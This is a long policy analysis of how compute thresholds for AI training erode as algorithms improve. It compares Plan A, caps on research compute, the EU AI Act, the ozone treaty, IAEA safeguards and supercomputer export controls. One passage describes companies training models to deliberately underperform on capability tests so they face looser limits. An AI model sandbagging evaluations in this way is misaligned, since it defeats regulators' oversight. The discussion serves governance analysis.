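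Falling compute requirements set the last deadline. Suppose a university-sized cluster can do a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 100 H100s about 117 days at full speed. The table shows how long it would be before such a cluster could train a system that needs 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP with today's methods. The first row uses Ho's best guess for the present rate of progress, and the others assume slower progress, with the slowdown measured on a logarithmic scale.

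| Algorithmic progress | g | Years if the system needs 10^28 FLOP today | Years if it needs 10^30 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rate | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Half speed | 3.2 | 8 | 12 |
| One-third speed | 2.2 | 12 | 18 |

The scenario's deal has to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. Even if the dangerous system needs 10^30 FLOP when the deal begins, g has to stay below about 3.5 on average. Slowing algorithmic progress to half its present rate would be barely enough. If the system needs only 10^28 FLOP, the governments would have to slow progress to about a third of its present rate. Better chips would also shorten these times, although under the plan new AI chips go to inspected sites, so universities couldn't simply buy them.

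Inspection then stops giving assurance, even if the inspectors do their job perfectly. Knowing where 98.5 per cent of chips are is valuable when a dangerous project needs a large part of the world's supply, but the missing 1.5 per cent could supply a great many projects that need only a hundred chips each. Alexander writes that once academic hardware is enough, "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers", and neither government can sign a deal that protects it against cheating. He expects this to take a few decades and thinks preventing it altogether might require authoritarian measures.

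Plan A therefore has no declining FLOP threshold, but its timetable still depends on g. It would use the time before the deadline to make AI trustworthy, whereas a declining schedule would try to postpone the deadline by restricting smaller and smaller runs. New ways to detect secret projects could also postpone the deadline. AI 2040 expresses hope for reliable lie detectors and for AI auditors that can search private records without revealing them to a government, though neither would help much against a project that nobody had thought to investigate.

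### Forethought's objection

Forethought argues that letting training runs grow would undermine the attempt to slow algorithmic progress, because improvements that depend on scale are much harder to overlook in very large runs. It gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as older networks, instead of 1,000 times, and researchers could hardly miss it. Methods that are useless at today's scale might also start to work in larger runs. Under the plan, training runs would become a million times larger by 2035, while researchers would be asked not to find these methods, or at least not to use them.

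The AI Futures Project sees a possible advantage in the same fact. In its list of open questions, it asks how regulators could encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, because these would help legal projects and not hidden ones. If that is possible, Forethought's objection is less serious than it first seems. Legal developers would improve faster than planned, but the ceiling limits capability, so the governments could respond by allowing only smaller runs.

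Scale-dependence protects better against small projects than against a hidden state project in the deal's early years. If a state hid 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, its largest runs might be only about 70 times smaller than the largest legal ones, and it would get most of the saving from a method that works best at large scale. The gap would widen only as the legal data centres grew. A university cluster, thousands of times smaller than the state's hidden project, would get much less of the saving.

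Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that the effect of scale may be small from one year to the next. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new methods are about 3 times as efficient as last year's in a training run of the new, larger size, and 2.5 times in one of the old size. Davidson is writing about automated research on a fixed supply of chips, not about Plan A. But if he is right, larger runs add little to each year's algorithmic progress, which weakens Forethought's objection. Small yearly effects could still add up over a millionfold increase in compute.

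The AI Futures Project's list of open questions includes a different criticism of Plan A, from Davidson. He calls the plan's growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch it to AI research if the deal collapsed. The group agrees that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. The disadvantage, according to the formula above, is that the legal projects stop extending their lead over the hidden one if F stops growing. A secret cluster that would hardly matter in Plan A could then become a serious strategic advantage.

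### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

The group's next proposals would regulate how companies divide their compute between research and other work. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes rules that the United States could impose on its own companies before any deal with China. They expect these rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

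Under one option in Plan A, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. A company would therefore gain little by passing off valuable secret research as safety work, so auditors would not need to decide whether each project was really about safety.

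The percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured what the models could do. It might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and add private tests that companies cannot train for. If models improved too quickly, the government would allow less compute for research. It would not need to estimate g, because the score reflects better algorithms, better data and larger runs.

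Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They would prefer to limit risk directly once assessors are ready, for example to less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit could still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler cap on compute for research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on such research and 19 per cent on serving customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use it to agree on Plan A or on the halt that MIRI proposes.

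Like a fixed FLOP threshold, a cap set at a fixed share of a company's compute weakens over time, in this case because the company's total compute grows. If that total doubles every year, 15 per cent of it will be as much research compute in a little over two years as 64 per cent is now. The cap would have to fall as companies bought more chips, and fall further if research became more productive. Adjusting it by measured capability, as in the August proposal, would account for both.

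The share also has to be verifiable. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe a system in which companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Companies could cheat by using outside computers or mislabelling research. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more research compute than the rule allows.

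### When the capability measure is wrong

The government needs to judge what the models can do correctly, as well as count compute correctly. Underestimating their capabilities leaves companies too much compute for research or, in Plan A, leads the two governments to raise the ceiling too early. Overestimating them holds back useful work. Underestimating is harder to undo, because a government can cut research later but cannot make a company forget how it trained a dangerous model.

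Companies would also have a reason to push the measure down, because a high score would bring tighter limits. A company might use the trick that Heim and Koessler describe and tune its model to fail. Private tests, which usually stop developers from raising scores by training on the answers, would make this harder but not impossible, since a company could train a model to underperform on anything that looked like a test. Lifland and colleagues would give outside assessors access to companies' internal models, which would at least prevent a company from showing them only a weaker one.

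Even a test conducted honestly can underestimate what a model can do. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they get more compute per task than they had in training. Tillman expects this to make dangerous capabilities much harder to test for. A regulator that stops a test after an hour may miss what the same model can do in a week, or what a rich user could do with thousands of copies.

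Whether an error grows matters more than its size. Suppose the capability measure is always too low by the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute. The limit is then about a year behind if g is 3, or less than six months if g is 10, but the gap does not grow in compute terms. An error in the assumed rate of a declining schedule, by contrast, compounds every year. Measuring capability therefore has an advantage over a declining schedule, as long as the tests stay difficult enough. If models reach the top of the scale, or learn to hide more of what they can do as they improve, the error will grow as well.

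A government could offset some of these errors by using a capability measure together with a FLOP threshold. The threshold can stop a large run before it starts, when there is no model to test, and test scores can show that the threshold has become too high. But the government would have no scores from outside the monitored companies and data centres, so it couldn't use them to correct the threshold there.

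## Who sets the number: the EU AI Act, the ozone treaty and nuclear safeguards

Somebody needs the authority to change a compute threshold, whether a government corrects it from test scores or from an estimate of g. No international body has that authority over AI training yet, but three existing arrangements deal with similar numbers. The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to a compute threshold and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend that threshold. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits substances that destroy the ozone layer, and its members have tightened the limits several times. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, its figure for the amount that may be enough for a bomb.

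| | EU compute threshold | Ozone limits | IAEA plutonium figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The Commission | Any member state | The agency, on expert advice |
| Evidence | Technical developments such as better algorithms | Reports from three expert panels, at least every four years | Knowledge of weapon design, much of it secret |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or national governments object | All members by consensus, or a two-thirds vote with majorities of both developed and developing countries | The agency, without a treaty vote |
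| Who is bound | Companies that offer models in the EU | Every member state | Nobody directly, since the figure only guides inspections |
| Time needed | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change | About a year from proposal to legal force | No set period |
| Record | No change since the Act took effect in 2024 | Repeatedly tightened | No change since the 1970s |

The ozone limits need the agreement of the most governments, yet they are the only numbers in the table that have moved.

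### What the EU threshold is meant to catch

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. These two routes make an outdated threshold less harmful than it would be in a ban.

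Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the number. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts the change through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't need a new vote on the Act itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a vote in favour. This is slower than the 30-day emergency powers in MIRI's draft. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a threshold set to match a fixed capability becomes about 32 per cent too high in three months and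 73 per cent in six.

It is harder to decide what the threshold should track. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because a law meant to cover the leading models of a particular year would have named the year. On that reading, the threshold should rise as the leading models get larger, much like a deterrence trigger based on a rival's lead.

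The two readings already give very different numbers. In 2023 the EU settled on 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train that year's largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra (about 5 x 10^25). By late 2025 the largest known runs had reached about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold kept at a fifth of the largest run would have risen to about 10^26. A threshold tied to the capabilities of a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would instead have fallen to about 1.1 x 10^24, if g is 3. The Commission could defend a tenfold increase or a ninefold cut, depending on what it thinks the threshold is for.

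### Reasons to move it up or down

Heim and Koessler give more weight to better knowledge of the risks than to better algorithms. Regulators set a low threshold as a precaution, partly because they are unsure which models are dangerous. If tests show that the models just above the threshold pose little risk, it should rise over time so that regulators can concentrate on the others.

According to Heim and Koessler, algorithmic progress is the usual reason to lower the threshold, but like cheaper chips, it also brings more startups and academics under the rules, which is a reason to raise it. They call this a possible regulatory dilemma. No technical measurement can resolve it, because even a precise value of g would not determine how much burden is acceptable.

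They also criticise the wording of Article 51(3). Its reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips don't make a given training run more dangerous. The article leaves out two of the considerations they think matter most: better understanding of which models are risky, and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

A regulator could avoid repeated decisions by writing a rule instead of a number. One such rule would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, describes several problems with this. Developers could not plan around a number that changes whenever a competitor announces a larger model. A leading company could also time its compute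 disclosures to influence the threshold. Most seriously, the rule might miss models that reach similar capabilities with much less compute. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the existing EU threshold.

### The number of models pushes the threshold up

Most of the pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold, because so many developers now exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306.

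To get these figures, they projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate is partly a judgement, because it combines a historical rate of 6.3 with a more detailed projection of 3.4 and gives the projection three times the weight.

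The number of regulated models could be higher or lower than the forecast. The forecast includes models that companies may never offer in Europe, as well as image and video generators that might not count as general-purpose under the Act. But the underlying database covers only notable models, and the forecast leaves out modified versions, some of which could also be subject to the rules. Such counts are uncertain, as Erben and colleagues' projections show, ranging from 25 models to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

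A higher threshold would help for a while. Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. That is about half as many as they expect above 10^25, but well over twice the number above 10^25 in April 2025. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a much steadier number, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

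Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, based on the number of models it covers, gains in capability and evidence of better algorithms. Since the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, each review would have to allow for compute to roughly double before the next. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because this would suddenly bring in many older models. They would rather use other rules for capabilities that have spread to smaller developers.

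This makes sense for a reporting rule. An office with a limited staff learns more from examining 15 new models closely than from processing 165 files. But the argument doesn't apply to a ban. If a capability is too dangerous to permit, it shouldn't be allowed just because 165 developers can now reach it. Having more developers still gives the agency enforcing a ban more sites to inspect. Similar growth in the number of ordinary users led the United States to keep raising its export threshold for supercomputers.

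### A power the Commission has not used

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by early December 2026. The official text of July still gives 10^25, although the Parliament and Council had by then amended other parts of the Act. That amendment dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

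In January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). In July, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher threshold (MLex, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025). The Commission also planned to brief national governments on an update (MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*).

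By February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The other criteria for systemic risk were listed among the items to leave aside. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

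A likely difficulty is that the evidence supports opposite changes. The number of models is a reason to raise the threshold to 10^26, while models such as DeepSeek-R1 are a reason to lower it or use a different measure. Raising the threshold could also look careless in a year of serious incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, signatories argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous abilities to carry out cyberattacks (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their use of compute. Without that capacity, the Commission could change the threshold but could not reliably check whether models exceed it.

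The European Commission has a clear legal mandate to change its threshold and needs no supporting vote, yet it has left the threshold alone for more than two years. An international body in which the United States and China each have a veto will probably find changing a limit harder. But the EU case is only weak evidence about a ban, because the Commission can designate dangerous models individually without changing the threshold, so it loses little by waiting.

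### How the ozone treaty lowers its limits

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each group of ozone-destroying chemicals a country may produce and consume. In 1987 its drafters expected to learn more about the damage and the alternatives, so they gave member countries a way to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

Under Article 6 of the ozone treaty, panels of experts assess the evidence at least every four years. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another how ozone loss affects health and the environment, and another the available technologies and their costs. Any member can then propose an adjustment under Article 2(9), and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The members have to try for consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two-thirds of the votes, provided these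 include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. In practice, they have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

An adjustment binds every member six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, formally notifies them of it, unless the decision sets another date. Governments don't have to ratify it, and it binds even countries that voted against it. A country can avoid it only by leaving the treaty, which takes a year's notice. Adding a new chemical, by contrast, requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

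Members used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990. They tightened the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and these adjustments took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months later. They also added new chemicals by amendment, which took effect in August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting. At g = 3, a compute threshold would be about twice as high as it should be after the shorter delay and about ten times as high after the longer one.

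The limits on CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, show how much the procedure lowered the treaty's limits. The treaty regulates CFC-12 together with four similar chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The cuts below apply to developed countries' total production and consumption of all five, compared with 1986 levels.

| Meeting | Intermediate cuts | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 per cent from mid-1993, 50 per cent from mid-1998 | None |
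| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from 1994 | 1996 |

The members first planned to halve their use of these chemicals. Five years later, they agreed to end it within just over three years, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund set up in London paid for much of their switch to alternatives.

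A compute treaty could copy the ozone treaty's separate procedures for changing a number and for extending the treaty to something new. The voting rule may be harder to copy. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users considerable power. A similar rule based on AI chips would give the United States, and perhaps China, something close to the veto over the technical body in MIRI's draft.

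### Why ozone was an easier problem

Scientists could measure the harm that the treaty was meant to prevent. In 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that the ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned drastically each spring. The treaty's members first agreed to a partial cut in CFCs, partly as a precaution, before researchers had established that CFCs were the cause. They agreed to a complete phase-out only after aircraft measurements and a major scientific review in 1988 had made the link clear.

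A limit on dangerous AI training might never get that second stage of evidence, because it is meant to keep anyone from building the system whose effects would prove the danger. Tests of weaker models can provide warnings, and accidents might provide more, but governments that wait for the equivalent of the ozone hole could be waiting for a disaster they cannot reverse. Ozone loss developed over years and slowed when emissions fell, whereas stopping training does not remove copies of a model that already exist.

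Substitutes mattered at least as much as the science. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was developing replacements it could sell when it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the technology panels, whose members included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals. Their reports showed companies and governments that they could eliminate many uses faster than they had thought. Each cut encouraged more work on alternatives, which made the next cut cheaper.

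The treaty worked less smoothly where substitutes were poor. Developed countries agreed to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil, by 2005. But the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely because growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes said they had no adequate replacement.

The obvious substitute for a large AI training run is a smaller run with better methods, which makes a compute threshold obsolete. Research on refrigerants made the ozone treaty cheaper to obey, but research on training makes it easier to reach a forbidden capability with a permitted amount of compute. A closer equivalent to the new refrigerants would be specialised AI systems that do useful work, such as designing medicines, without the general abilities that a ban is meant to prevent. Governments would find it easier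 to lower the threshold if companies could make money from these systems instead of from general ones. But governments might still fear that a rival would gain a military advantage by cheating, which was never a serious worry with refrigerators.

The chemicals also stay equally harmful. A tonne of CFC-12 released in 1996 did about as much damage as a tonne released in 1987, so a deadlocked meeting left the existing protection in place, whereas a fixed compute threshold would protect less as algorithms improved. The treaty compares the chemicals using a conversion factor called ozone-depleting potential, which members can revise under Article 2(9) as they learn more. A compute treaty could do the same by leaving its limit at 10^24 FLOP and multiplying the FLOP in each new run by an efficiency factor. After two years at g = 3, each operation would count as nine. This is mathematically the same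 as cutting the threshold to a ninth, but governments might find it easier to accept as a technical correction, though they would still have to agree on g.

Finally, scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the atmosphere. Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions of another banned CFC had risen after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Air samples show total emissions even if nobody knows where the factory is. Training runs leave no such trace, and secret improvements in algorithms are even harder to detect.

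### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's figure is more like a compute threshold, because better-designed weapons need less material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which most states without nuclear weapons have accepted, the agency must be able to detect in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The agreement doesn't give a number, but the agency's glossary sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out.

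The 8-kilogram figure determines how carefully inspectors must measure and how often they must visit, but a country may own far more than that without breaking any rule. The figure dates from a 1967 United Nations expert report, and the agency adopted it in the 1970s on the advice of a standing group of safeguards experts.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that 8 kilograms was much too high and proposed cutting the significant quantity to 1 kilogram. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with a force of about 20 kilotons. They estimated that a country with advanced skills could get the same force from 3 kilograms, and one kiloton from 1 kilogram, while a country with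 little skill would need about 3 kilograms for one kiloton. A one-kiloton explosion would still devastate a city centre. The US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one explosive device.

The agency kept the figure. Its definition allows for the plutonium lost in converting the material and manufacturing the weapon, so a country would have to divert more than the finished bomb contains. This is reasonable for a country's first weapon, but losses alone would hardly explain the eightfold difference between the agency's figure and Cochran and Paine's estimates. A country could also recover much of the scrap and use it in a second weapon.

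Cost and practicality probably counted too. Governments held the agency's budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, and a lower figure would have required more inspections and finer measurements. At the largest plants, inspectors could not reliably detect the loss of even 8 kilograms. In *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990), Marvin Miller calculated that measurement errors of about 1 per cent at a large plant separating plutonium from spent fuel would add up over a year, so that a state would have to divert roughly 250 kilograms before the accounts alone reliably raised an alarm. That is about 31 significant quantities at 8 kilograms each, or 250 at 1 kilogram. The agency also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks, but a lower figure would have made the gap between its goal and what it could measure larger and more embarrassing.

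After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency put more effort into finding undeclared activities. This made the exact figure less important. A compute treaty might develop similarly, since an exact threshold is of little use against a cluster inspectors don't know about.

Keeping an outdated number is much safer for plutonium than it would be for compute. On Cochran and Paine's estimates, the plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton explosion fell by about half in the fifty years after Nagasaki. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), it halves in under eight months. Physics also limits how little plutonium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, while nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training compute. If Cochran and Paine were right, the IAEA's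 figure has been up to eight times too high for decades. At g = 3, a compute threshold that was correct when it was set would be eight times too high after about 23 months.

The evidence is hard to share in both cases. The states that know most about small nuclear weapons keep their designs secret, and could hardly prove that the 8-kilogram threshold was too high without helping others to build them. Publishing AI companies' secret training methods to justify a lower compute threshold would similarly help others to use those methods.

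A compute treaty could also borrow the exemption limit in the standard safeguards agreement. A state can ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material from inspection, up to 1 kilogram of plutonium. This limit applies to the country's total, so a government cannot keep dozens of exempt kilograms in different buildings. MIRI's draft exempts each cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents separately, so it would also need a national limit to prevent many small clusters from adding up to a large one.

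## Supercomputer export controls: a threshold that rose as computers spread

For about two decades, the United States and its allies limited exports of fast computers that could help other countries design weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. Governments had to keep raising that threshold because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. A threshold for AI training would have to fall as algorithms become more efficient, but the same spread of computing power limits how far governments can lower it.

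### From a list of machines to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed American approval (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). Requiring approval became impractical once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department removed export controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT.

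Supercomputers were easier to track because only the United States and Japan made the leading models. Under a 1984 accord, the two governments coordinated sales of about ten named machines. American officials applied the same rules to new computers that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a published limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculate a computer's MTOPS rating from its hardware. The rating measures peak speed, whereas a training threshold counts total operations.

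In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while buyers in Iran or North Korea could get almost nothing. The table shows the limits for China, Russia, India and similar countries. Its figures come from Goodman and colleagues and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The figures for 1996 to 2000 cover civilian customers, and military customers had a lower limit.

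| Decided | Limit in MTOPS | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | United States and Japan |
| 1993 | 1,500 | United States and Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Clinton administration |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clinton administration |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Clinton administration |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clinton administration |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton administration |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Bush administration |

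The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year on average. A fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing performance levels instead, but governments continued to set each threshold separately. According to Goodman and colleagues, American officials tended to put off reviews until they faced considerable pressure from industry.

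### A range between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which wanted a more objective way to choose the limit. They argued that export controls make sense only if some important military task requires a powerful computer, a hostile country can use the results, and governments can control who gets such computers.

They used these conditions to derive a test with two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control, including any that the hostile country can build itself, because a limit below that speed burdens sellers without stopping determined buyers. The upper bound is the lowest speed that is enough for a military use still out of the hostile country's reach, since a higher limit would let that country buy a computer fast enough for that use. A threshold is defensible only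 if it lies between the two. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, export controls can no longer prevent that use.

To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at a computer's size, age and price, how many had been sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge machines, many through third parties. A customer could buy a small one legally and add processors later without telling the company. The researchers judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

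For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military applications how small a computer they could use. One group of research tasks, including radar signal processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Military operations such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible in 1995, but by their forecast it would be out of date within about two years.

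Better algorithms also lower the upper bound. Goodman and colleagues noted that the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall gradually as methods and software improve, and that a breakthrough can reduce it sharply. They added that scientists with poor hardware may have more reason to look for such improvements. In the 1990s, though, the controls weakened mainly because hardware got faster.

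New uses that needed more computing power kept appearing, so the government could stop trying to control the old uses and raise the limit to cover only the new ones. By 1995 it had already lost control of some of the most important uses. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, far below the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. They were unsure whether the remaining uses justified export controls as strongly as nuclear weapons and code-breaking once had.

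The Clinton administration's limit of 7,000 for civilian customers was at the top of the defensible range. Its limit for military customers was 2,000, less than half the bottom of that range. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked officials how they had chosen the military limit, and they could not explain it (*Export Controls*, 1998).

### Clusters raise the lower bound

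Goodman and colleagues based the lower bound on single machines and gave little weight to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked by a network. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent parts, such as some kinds of image analysis, but badly when processors had to exchange data constantly, as in weather prediction.

By May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee had found clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). This was more than four times the level the 1995 study had forecast for the end of the decade, and two and a half times the limit President Clinton set in August 2000. GAO concluded that limits on individual machines were therefore ineffective. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of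 security". An Indian facility that the United States had blacklisted over the risk of weapons development was advertising its own cluster design.

Officials disagreed about how useful clusters would be to a hostile country. Building a cluster was easier than running it, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An internal Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters didn't match the overall performance of the best single machines. The State Department replied that countries unable to import large computers could still use clusters for most of the same tasks. Both points can be true, since a weapons programme can tolerate considerable inconvenience. The lower bound had risen for most uses, but by less for those that needed constant communication between processors.

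### Half of the analysis

Congress also wanted the administration to consider the upper bound. A law passed in late 1997 required the president, before raising certain limits, to report on whether other countries could supply comparable computers, what military uses the new limit would permit, and how those uses would affect American security.

GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate. It had already criticised the basis for the 1996 limits, saying that Goodman and colleagues had given no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and that nobody had assessed what hostile countries might do with them. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The 1995 study was mainly concerned with the resale and upgrading of American machines, so this finding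 is a weaker objection to it than it seems. But the study's estimates of when tracking became too difficult were vague, ranging from about 200 machines sold to several thousand.

In January 2001, President Clinton raised the limit from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS. In *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, GAO's Westin (2001) told a Senate committee that Clinton's report to Congress discussed clusters but not the full range of military uses or their effects on security. Computers below the new limit could run all but four of the 194 military applications listed in a 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study. The Defense Department didn't expect clusters to reach 85,000 MTOPS until the end of the year, so the government gave up control almost a year before it had to.

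The next increase followed a letter from a coalition of computer companies. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be sold in large numbers from early 2002. President Bush's report named ten companies that would sell them. When auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and what they believed they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that threshold met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own needs.

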